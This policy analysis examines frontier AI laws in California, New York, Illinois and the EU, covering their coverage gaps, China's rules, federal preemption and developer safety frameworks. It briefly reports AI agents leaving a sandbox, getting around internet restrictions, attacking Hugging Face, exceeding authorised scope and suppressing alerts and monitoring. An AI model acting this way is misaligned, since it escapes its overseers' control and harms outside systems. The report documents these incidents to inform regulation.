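Neither law guaranteed that a rival with an equally capable model would take similar precautions, because the rival could have set its own threshold higher, as Dogwood did in the earlier example.

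### Pauses, an inquiry and an export ban

Developers also stopped some of their own work during the year. The table draws on KQED, *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and September reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| When announced or reported | Developer | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | An unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted on the website GitHub |
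| August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Cyber evaluations by outside organisations; its riskier training environments, for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent got around internet restrictions |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope |

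Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act required a developer to pause after a particular kind of incident, and no regulator publicly ordered these pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic had both weakened their earlier promises to pause, so they did more than their current policies required. They paused after their agents had entered other organisations' systems, while regulators and legislators were asking questions. The laws may have added to that pressure, but the companies decided how long to wait and what counted as safe enough to resume.

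The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, was also investigating several AI companies, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. According to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

The US government had taken its most forceful step before any of these incidents became public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release, according to CSIS. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe", but the order that followed in June only invited companies to give the government early access for testing. The federal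 Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as it already did for Anthropic and OpenAI.

The export-control directive of 12 June was mandatory and cut off access to Mythos and Fable for people who were not US citizens. The government issued it without using a computation threshold or a developer's safety framework. Europeans lost access regardless of what the AI Act required of Anthropic. Such a rule can keep a dangerous capability away from foreign users, but it gives other countries no say over how a US company tests its models.

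### How much credit the laws deserve

Supporters of the laws can reasonably say that 2026 was too early for a verdict. Two of the three state laws had not taken effect, and the Commission had held its powers for only a few months. SB 53 was also meant mainly to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al.) argues that legislating too early may lock in bad rules, while legislating late may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by showing governments what developers know. The AI Act gave the Commission some of this information in 2026, since companies briefed it before going public and later had to answer its questions.

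The rules also fell short for reasons other than being new. California's law was in force in July, but its definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. New York and Illinois will start using the same definition in 2027 unless they amend it. The most detailed public account of the attack came from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, because OpenAI chose to let them investigate. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

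Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote the Californian and New York bills, sought more than those laws provided. In September, they joined an Illinois legislator in asking the companies to agree a safety pact among themselves, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Congress may also press for more disclosure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies report safety incidents.

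On the public record, the frontier AI laws were better at providing information than at limiting what developers did. The companies themselves decided to pause training and restrict Astra, the US government used export controls to cut off foreign users, and California's attorney general went to court under laws that predate frontier AI.

Parts of this judgment are uncertain because the reports are confidential. California exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from its public records law, according to the copy of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, and developers submit them through a confidential channel that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. Snow told legislators that the Hugging Face attack did not require a report, which does not rule out a voluntary one. OpenAI may also have reported other events. In October, it disclosed that agents used inside the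 company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That comes closer to SB 53's category of deception, but the public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report or what officials did with it.

Enforcement can be equally hard to see. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was still "unclear" whether any company was complying with the law. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual summaries in January 2027. These summaries may show whether developers reported any critical safety incidents in the law's first year, but the office must anonymise and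 combine the reports, so readers may not learn which companies sent them.

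## Which developers, countries and activities fall outside the rules?

Frontier AI laws can cover most of the frontier by regulating only a few companies. Schwab and colleagues counted a country as having a frontier developer only if a company headquartered there had trained a model at or above the US states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. As of 30 July 2026, they found none in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which include the UK, Japan, South Korea, France and Canada. The most capable models come mostly from the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, xAI has offices there, and all five offer AI services in Europe. The EU and California can therefore reach nearly every leading developer outside China, which is the best argument for treating their laws as worldwide rules.

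The table shows how far the rules reach eight well-known developers once all four laws are in force.

| Developer | Based in | EU duties for the most capable models | Frontier duties in California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | California | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | California | Yes | Yes, judging by its own compliance framework |
| Google DeepMind | London, with a Californian parent | Yes | Probably |
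| Meta | California | Yes, although it refused to sign the Code | Probably |
| Mistral | France | Yes | No, on outside estimates of its computation |
| Alibaba | China | If it offers a model above 10^25 FLOP in the EU | Only for a model above 10^26 FLOP |
| DeepSeek | China | If it offers a model above 10^25 FLOP in the EU | Not for its models as of October 2025 |

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so parts of the table are uncertain. The three models that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS infers that the full duties in California's SB 53 would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. They probably apply to more companies, because outsiders cannot estimate the computation behind every model, and Anthropic already publishes a framework to comply with the law.

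### China's rules and voluntary frameworks

China regulates AI heavily, but mostly for purposes other than those of frontier AI rules. Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, describes a mixture of binding regulations and voluntary technical standards rather than a single AI law, with the Cyberspace Administration of China as the main regulator. Companies must register an AI service before launch if regulators think it could shape public opinion or mobilise people. They must also obtain their training data legally, label AI-generated content, and prevent output that endangers national security or spreads terrorism, violence or false information. AI companion apps must remind users that they are not talking to a person and make them take breaks.

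Registration gives Chinese officials a chance to stop a service before the public can use it. None of the four frontier AI laws requires a developer to register a model before releasing it, although New York and Illinois require a statement about the company. But the Chinese rules mainly concern the content a service provides to the public, whereas SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice also concern what a model could help someone do. These concerns overlap when a filter blocks instructions for making a weapon. None of the Chinese rules Chee describes requires a developer to test whether its model could escape human control, or to publish a safety framework.

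China's main regulation on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. It does not cover a Chinese company that uses a model only internally or offers it only abroad.

The voluntary documents are much closer to Western practice. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed commitments drawn up by an industry alliance to test models before release and manage risks throughout a model's life. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, mass persuasion and loss of control, and sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings. That September, a Chinese standards committee included loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction among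 the risks in its own governance framework.

The agreement on method that CSIS found in Europe and America extends partly to China, but the Chinese documents lack legal force. A Chinese developer that ignores them faces no fine, and American developers were in much the same position before SB 53. If Beijing wanted a frontier law, its officials could start from an existing draft list of risks.

### When the laws reach a Chinese developer

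Suppose Elm, a Chinese company with annual revenue of $1 billion, trains a model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Elm exceeds every threshold in the four laws, so its duties depend on where and how it supplies the model.

| What Elm does | EU | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access in Europe and the United States | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties if it serves New Yorkers |
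| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Full duties, but harder to enforce | Within the law's wording, but untested in court | Probably, but untested in court |
| Serves customers only in China | None | Within the law's wording, but a court would probably disagree | None |

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Free models are also covered if they are supplied as part of a commercial activity. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

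California's law has no explicit geographical limit, as Gluck points out. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". To "deploy" a model means to make it available for others to use, modify or copy, which fits publishing weights well. But Californian courts generally presume that a state law does not govern conduct entirely outside the state, and they can hear a case against a foreign company only if there is some connection between the company and California.

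New York's RAISE Act requires the model to have been at least partly developed, deployed or operated in the state. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) thought it unclear whether this difference from California's law would leave any developer covered by one state and not the other. A paid service with customers in Manhattan would seem to meet New York's test, but it is less certain that a free download from a website abroad would.

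Enforcing the rules against Elm is harder than extending them to it. The Commission can fine Elm or order it to withdraw the model from the EU market, but a fine is difficult to collect from a company with no European assets, and a withdrawal order does not delete copies that people have already downloaded. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official permission, so if the Commission asked for Elm's test records, Elm might have to break either EU or Chinese law. The Chinese government could remove this conflict by giving permission, and an agreement with the EU could commit it to doing so.

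Real Chinese developers have often been below the thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in October 2025 that SB 53 would not capture DeepSeek's latest models, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable American ones. A rough calculation for an older model, V3, shows how far below the limit a capable model can be. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, a word or piece of a word. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

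6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The compute used to train DeepSeek's V3 was a third of the EU threshold and about one-thirtieth of the states' threshold. DeepSeek built R1, the model that alarmed American legislators in January 2025, on V3. The European Commission could still have designated such a model individually.

There is little evidence that Chinese developers comply with the rules. The leading ones had not signed the EU's Code by January 2026, and the public does not know how Chinese companies answered the Commission's requests for information that August. A company whose models were all trained with less than 10^26 FLOP may not have had to comply with California's rules.

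### Countries with no frontier developer of their own

Schwab and colleagues studied what governments do when other countries build the most capable models. Their study covered nineteen countries across nine regions, plus the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI, then read the full texts. They recorded each relevant rule and each completed search that found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

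A review of twenty jurisdictions found 101 documents containing 382 relevant provisions, of which 85 were binding. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had none of their own. Binding rules were especially rare for evaluation, at six of 136 provisions. Outside the EU, no model developer had a binding duty to report a serious incident. The review excluded defence, partly because governments often keep defence rules secret, and it did not measure compliance.

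The UK has no frontier AI law, although it had 44 relevant provisions, more than almost any other jurisdiction. The twelve binding ones are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on a model's developer. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, and in July 2026 it disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people nineteen times in ten test runs. But the institute can test only the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make a company change one. A UK frontier law would have a developer to regulate in Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is Californian.

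South Korea has gone further than any other country outside the EU in regulating frontier AI. Its 2025 Framework Act requires risk management, and a 2026 decree sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The strictest duties apply only if a model is also state of the art and meets a severity test. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no country outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of the Korean act as such a requirement, so South Korea is better treated as an exception. When their study closed, South Korea had no general duty to report AI incidents, although officials were consulting on a rule that might create one.

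Japan had 25 provisions and no binding law, yet companies may follow its guidance anyway. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The government's 2026 purchasing guideline requires suppliers to have their AI tested before use and checked again after a major update, but companies that don't sell to the government can ignore it.

Switzerland comes closest to the arrangement the claim describes. It had only one relevant document, and an expert reviewer explained that the country relies on the EU's AI Act to cover companies that also serve Swiss customers. When a developer makes its model safer to comply with the Act, the Swiss probably benefit too. But the Act gives Swiss officials no right to the incident reports the European Commission receives. Countries in this position depend on companies to warn them voluntarily, as Australia did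 in 2026.

Several poorer countries want more control over AI. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills with binding duties for developers, but none had passed by the end of July. Chilean experts did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form.

Schwab and colleagues also point out that every reporting duty they found covers only what one company or public body can see of its own systems. If five developers' models each failed in the same way in five countries, and no single failure was serious enough to report, no official covered by the study would have the job of connecting those failures. Copying California's law word for word in more countries would not give anyone that job.

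### Gaps inside the covered jurisdictions

California's legislators acknowledged that the threshold in SB 53 could miss some dangerous models. The law's opening findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that legislators may then need to pass another law.

Developers could soon match today's regulated models without crossing the thresholds, because they keep finding ways to do more with less computation. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a capability that takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP today would take 2 × 10^26 in eight months and 10^26 in sixteen, when it would no longer cross the states' threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would still cover the model for about another 27 months.

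The $500 million revenue test creates a different gap. It counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, but only for the previous calendar year. Including affiliates stops a corporation such as Alibaba from escaping the full duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But a start-up that earns $100 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would have the lighter duties until 2029. A laboratory that sells nothing would never reach the limit, however much money it raised. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had no product in 2025 when investors reportedly valued it at about $32 billion.

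Companies may also keep their most capable models for internal use, such as speeding up their own research. SB 53 partly covers this. A large developer must send the state regular summaries and explain in its framework how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The public learns less, because a company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and deployment doesn't include using the model internally or sharing it with an outside organisation mainly for testing.

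Birch, the developer in the earlier examples, has revenue of $300 million. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and used it only internally, it would not have to publish a transparency report, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents. In the EU, most of Birch's duties would begin only when it placed the model on the market. The Act's introductory text also suggests that a purely internal model is outside the rules unless it is essential to a product or affects people's rights.

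The EU's AI Act and South Korea's law exempt a whole system if it is used only for defence or national security, whereas SB 53 exempts only the risk from lawful federal activity. If Cedar, the large developer in the earlier examples, sold its model to both hospitals and the US military, it would still need a framework for the model under SB 53, but it could leave the military's lawful uses out of its risk assessment. It would still have to include risks from a foreign army's use of the same model.

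Neither approach lets other countries find out what a government is building in secret. Even a domestic law that covered secret military projects might not reassure them much, since the same government would usually decide what its inspectors could publish.

### How long would a safeguard delay access?

Gaps in the rules matter more if a restricted activity can move to places or actors that the rules do not reach, which is called leakage. For example, if Cedar's model refuses to help with hacking, a customer can wait until a developer outside the rules publishes one that will.

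Two estimates suggest the wait would be several months. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Suppose that on 1 January 2028 Cedar releases a model that can break into well-defended computers by itself, but blocks ordinary customers from using that ability. A developer outside the rules matches the ability four to seven months later and immediately publishes the weights. Cedar's safeguard has then delayed general access from 1 January to some time between 1 May and 1 August.

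This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The second developer adds no lasting safeguard. This is plausible for open-weight models, because users can retrain them to stop refusing requests.
- The lag stays the same. It could grow if Cedar's restrictions prevented rivals from training their models on its model's answers, or shrink if those rivals obtained more chips.
- The lag for this ability is close to the measured one. Developers may train their models to do well on public tests, in which case the real lag would be longer.
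- Cedar's safeguard works in the meantime. If thieves copied the weights or users found a way around the filter, the delay would be shorter.
- People can run the published model. The largest models need expensive hardware, so access would spread gradually after publication.

Four months can be valuable. If software companies used Cedar's model to find their own weaknesses and repaired 20% of the remaining ones each month, 41% would still be open to attack after four months and 21% after seven. The extra three months would roughly halve what attackers could exploit. The same delay helps much less against biological weapons, because nobody can repair human bodies like software, and building the capacity to make vaccines quickly takes years.

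The lag also limits how much restraint one group of countries can demand. If the EU and the three states made Cedar delay its release by six months, a rival four months behind could release first and have the most capable public model for two months. Cedar would lose customers, and the public would be exposed to the ability anyway. Legislators can ask for low-cost safeguards without worrying much about this, but a long delay would work only if the rival's government imposed one too.

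Some of this leakage comes from American and European developers. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones regardless of country of origin, and Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have all published weights. None of the four laws prohibits this. Cedar could lawfully publish its model's weights if it followed its framework and made the required disclosures, although the Commission might intervene in Europe. European and American legislators could therefore close some of the gap themselves.

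### Would a treaty close the gap?

A treaty that left out China or the United States would have the same gap, and some treaties would be worse than the present laws. An agreement between the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea would bind governments that have almost no frontier developers, whereas SB 53 already applies to companies in California. If the United States joined and China did not, Chinese developers could still publish comparable models in about the same four to seven months now estimated.

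The case for a treaty therefore depends on including both the United States and China, which would be difficult. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, a much smaller commitment than accepting limits on their own developers.

China could join a treaty, but it cannot join SB 53, which is a California law. Beijing could pass an identical law, and that would narrow the gap in coverage if Chinese officials enforced it. But neither country would have the right to check the other's enforcement, so each government would have to decide how strict to be while guessing how strict the other was.

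Even a treaty that included both would apply mainly to future models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Each capable open-weight model published before an agreement therefore permanently raises the level of ability available to anyone with enough hardware.

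## How easily can one government or developer change the rules?

Each of the four lawmakers can change its frontier AI law without consulting the other three, and Congress could override all three state laws at once. Developers can also rewrite the safety frameworks the laws require them to follow. Governments and companies have tried most of these changes since July 2025, and some were much easier than others.

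### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law, which is the basis of preemption, according to a 2023 Congressional Research Service primer reposted by ManufacturedHomeProNews. Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that says so, or by implication, for instance when nobody could obey both the federal rule and the state one.

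The table shows the main attempts to preempt state AI laws. Most of the dates come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Date | Step | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | None |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | None directly, but agencies may sue states or withhold money |
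| 20 March 2026 | The White House publishes a legislative framework | None, because it only recommends a law |
| 4 June 2026 | Two members of Congress publish a draft Great American AI Act | If passed, would preempt laws on AI development for three years |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seeks comments on a policy statement | None directly, but it could support lawsuits |
| 23 July 2026 | The same two members introduce the FRONTIER Act | If passed, would preempt laws in three areas, with no end date |
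| 19 November 2026 | One of them proposes floor preemption | If passed, would displace only weaker state laws |

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had proposed the moratorium, which would have taken federal money from states that enforced AI laws. Another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, offered the amendment that removed it (Butler 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). That November, Alvarez (2025) reported that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed.

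The 99 votes are weaker evidence of support for frontier AI laws than they look, because a senator who favoured a national standard could still object to barring states from enforcing their laws for ten years with no federal replacement. Jung (2026) concludes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

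The industry's main argument for preemption is the cost of obeying many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The argument is weaker for frontier developers than for companies that use AI in, say, hiring or health care. The count covers AI bills of every kind, but only three states have frontier laws, and those are nearly identical.

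### What an executive order can do to a state law

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot repeal or suspend a state statute. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made that point when Trump signed this one, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). But an order can tell agencies to use the powers Congress has already given them.

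Executive Order 14365 relies on lawsuits, funding conditions and agency statements. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The task force must still persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The order also made states that keep "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband programme, and directed agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants.

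The FTC's proposed statement came out of the same order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the statement describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as impliedly preempted to the extent that the law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which Butler directs, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out for companies how an agency interprets a statute, and a court can disagree with that interpretation.

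Agencies have been slow to carry out the order. The Department of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to identify onerous state laws. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May that the Justice Department had set up its task force in January but that the Commerce review had stalled.

At the end of November 2026, it was still unclear whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a statute. California can therefore keep enforcing SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

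### Colorado and Utah changed course without a ruling

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which is not a frontier law, required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

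Federal pressure was probably only part of the reason. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and legislators had postponed it in August 2025, months before the executive order. The lawsuits gave critics another argument against the law.

Utah's HB 286, a frontier AI bill, used the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP as California's law and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce the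 bill.

The same pressure did not stop New York or Illinois. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law five days after the FTC's vote. Both are Democrats who lead large states. The threat of a lawsuit seems to work best where a state's politicians already have doubts or belong to the president's party.

### What the FRONTIER Act would replace

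Congress can remove state laws much more reliably than the president can. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most developed attempt to do so. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the House referred it to two committees the day they introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Section 9(b) of the bill, in the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), says that no state or local government may adopt or enforce a rule imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

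- disclosure of catastrophic risks and of how a developer manages them
- audits and other independent checks concerning those risks
- reports to governments about safety and security incidents

These three areas cover most of what the state frontier laws require, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act as targets. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on such general laws, so the bill would probably not stop it. California and Illinois might also be able to keep their whistleblower protections, which fall outside those areas.

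The wording leaves room for litigation. A state could argue that a law passed before the federal act imposes no "new" obligation, though the ban on enforcing such laws and the sponsors' stated aim count against this. The incident clause covers safety incidents involving any AI model, whether or not the incidents could cause a catastrophe. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that courts might apply the preemption to laws that protect patients and consumers.

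ARI also objected to the timing, because preemption would begin at once while the federal system would take years to build. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce its rules on safety frameworks from that day. The new federal regulator would have until 28 August to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks and arrange a first audit. No US law would require a framework for up to a year. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready.

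### A stricter law with one set of authors

Once in operation, the FRONTIER Act would be stricter in several ways than the laws it displaced. It counts the theft of model weights and the loss of control of a model as critical safety incidents even if nobody gets hurt, so Cedar, the large developer in the earlier examples, would have to report the theft of its weights. Under the Act, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the attack on Hugging Face required no report.

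The federal bill would also cover some smaller companies. It counts a developer as large if, over 36 months, it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. Birch, with revenue of $300 million a year, is not subject to the full duties in the three states, but would be under the federal bill if it met the spending threshold.

Independent organisations licensed by the government would assess whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate as reducing risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor in Illinois can only check whether a company followed its own framework. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No official in California, New York or Illinois has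 that power under those states' frontier AI laws.

But fewer people would control the rules. An Under Secretary of Commerce, appointed by the Secretary, could raise the computation threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If the threshold rose from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the rules would no longer cover Birch or Cedar, which each used 2 × 10^26. The Under Secretary would have to give at least 180 days' notice and show that the new threshold still covered the models that present catastrophic risk. Congress would not have to vote, and California could not keep the old threshold for its own disclosure rules.

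The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued in a Q&A about the June draft that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure" because state attorneys general would share enforcement. The July bill kept shared enforcement. That would help if federal officials neglected to enforce a good rule, but not if they weakened the rule itself, because the states could enforce only the weakened version.

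### From full preemption to a floor

On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove preemption from the June draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The July bill preempted fewer subjects but dropped the draft's three-year limit.

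On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would displace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

If the final bill gave developers five days to report an incident, New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines would remain in force, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. The comparison would be harder if a state required more frequent audits than the federal law but applied them to fewer companies. A court that judged the state's law as a whole would have to decide whether frequency or coverage protects people more. If it judged each provision separately, developers might have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

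A federal floor might not provide the harmonised national approach that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, wants, but it would remove most of the risk that Congress could weaken all three state laws with a single vote. Each state could keep strengthening its own rules, and the federal minimum would still apply if a state repealed its rules.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues' November roundup. The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Obernolte had earlier hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

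Broad preemption will be harder to pass once the new Congress meets in January, and a federal floor will be difficult too. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a floor would need four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. President Trump, who has asked for a single federal standard, might veto a bill that let stricter state laws survive. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate along with every Democrat.

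*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in Washington on 1 December, Butler and Fiefia did not expect a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, and Schruers doubted how comprehensive any law would be. The state laws therefore look fairly safe from Congress for now, mostly because the parties disagree about what should replace them. That could change after a serious incident or another election. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, a new member of Congress who wrote SB 53, wants federal safety standards, independent verification and protection for whistleblowers.

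### Replacing state duties without repeal

Federal rules can also take over less visibly, through the state laws themselves. All three laws contain interoperability provisions, which let a developer meet a state duty by complying with an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, the provision covers only incident reports. In Illinois, it also covers safety frameworks and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*.

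A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer then files a declaration that it will follow the federal standard. After that, the state treats the developer as complying as long as it meets that standard, and a breach of the standard counts as a violation of state law.

Suppose a federal agency issued guidance asking developers to report incidents within ten days. California could accept this in place of its own 15-day deadline, but New York and Illinois, which have 72-hour deadlines, probably could not. If Cedar then filed its declaration in California, it could report incidents to the federal agency alone, because a federal rule can qualify as equivalent under SB 53 without requiring reports to the state. California's Office of Emergency Services might then receive no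 incident reports from Cedar, even though the state would still have a law on incident reports.

These provisions are much safer for the states than preemption because state officials decide which federal standards qualify and can revoke their approval if the federal government weakens a standard. Morrison Foerster suggests that the provisions also make courts less likely to find implied preemption, since a developer that can satisfy both governments with one set of actions faces no conflict. The provisions apply only to federal standards, so none of the three states could use them to accept an EU incident report or a future treaty body's rules.

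### What the EU postponed

The EU has also changed its law. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin. The Omnibus postponed the duties for systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit and education by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

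The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in force, including those for frontier models, and did not delay the Commission's power to enforce them. The one relevant delay was in the original AI Act, which gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The reason usually given for the postponement was that the technical standards companies needed were late, which mattered less for frontier developers because they already had the Code of Practice. But the EU can change a major law quickly when its institutions agree. The Parliament and the member states' governments made this change in about eight months, and they could postpone the frontier duties by the same procedure.

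US trade pressure has given European governments a reason to consider changing their rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. This pressure was aimed mainly at digital taxes and laws on online platforms, and it does not explain why the EU postponed its high-risk rules while leaving the frontier duties alone. But if the US applied the same pressure to frontier AI rules, European governments would have to weigh AI safety against the interests of their steelmakers and carmakers.

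### Developers can move their own limits

A company can change its safety framework faster than any legislature can change a law. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their dangers. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version added public roadmaps of planned safety work and regular risk reports.

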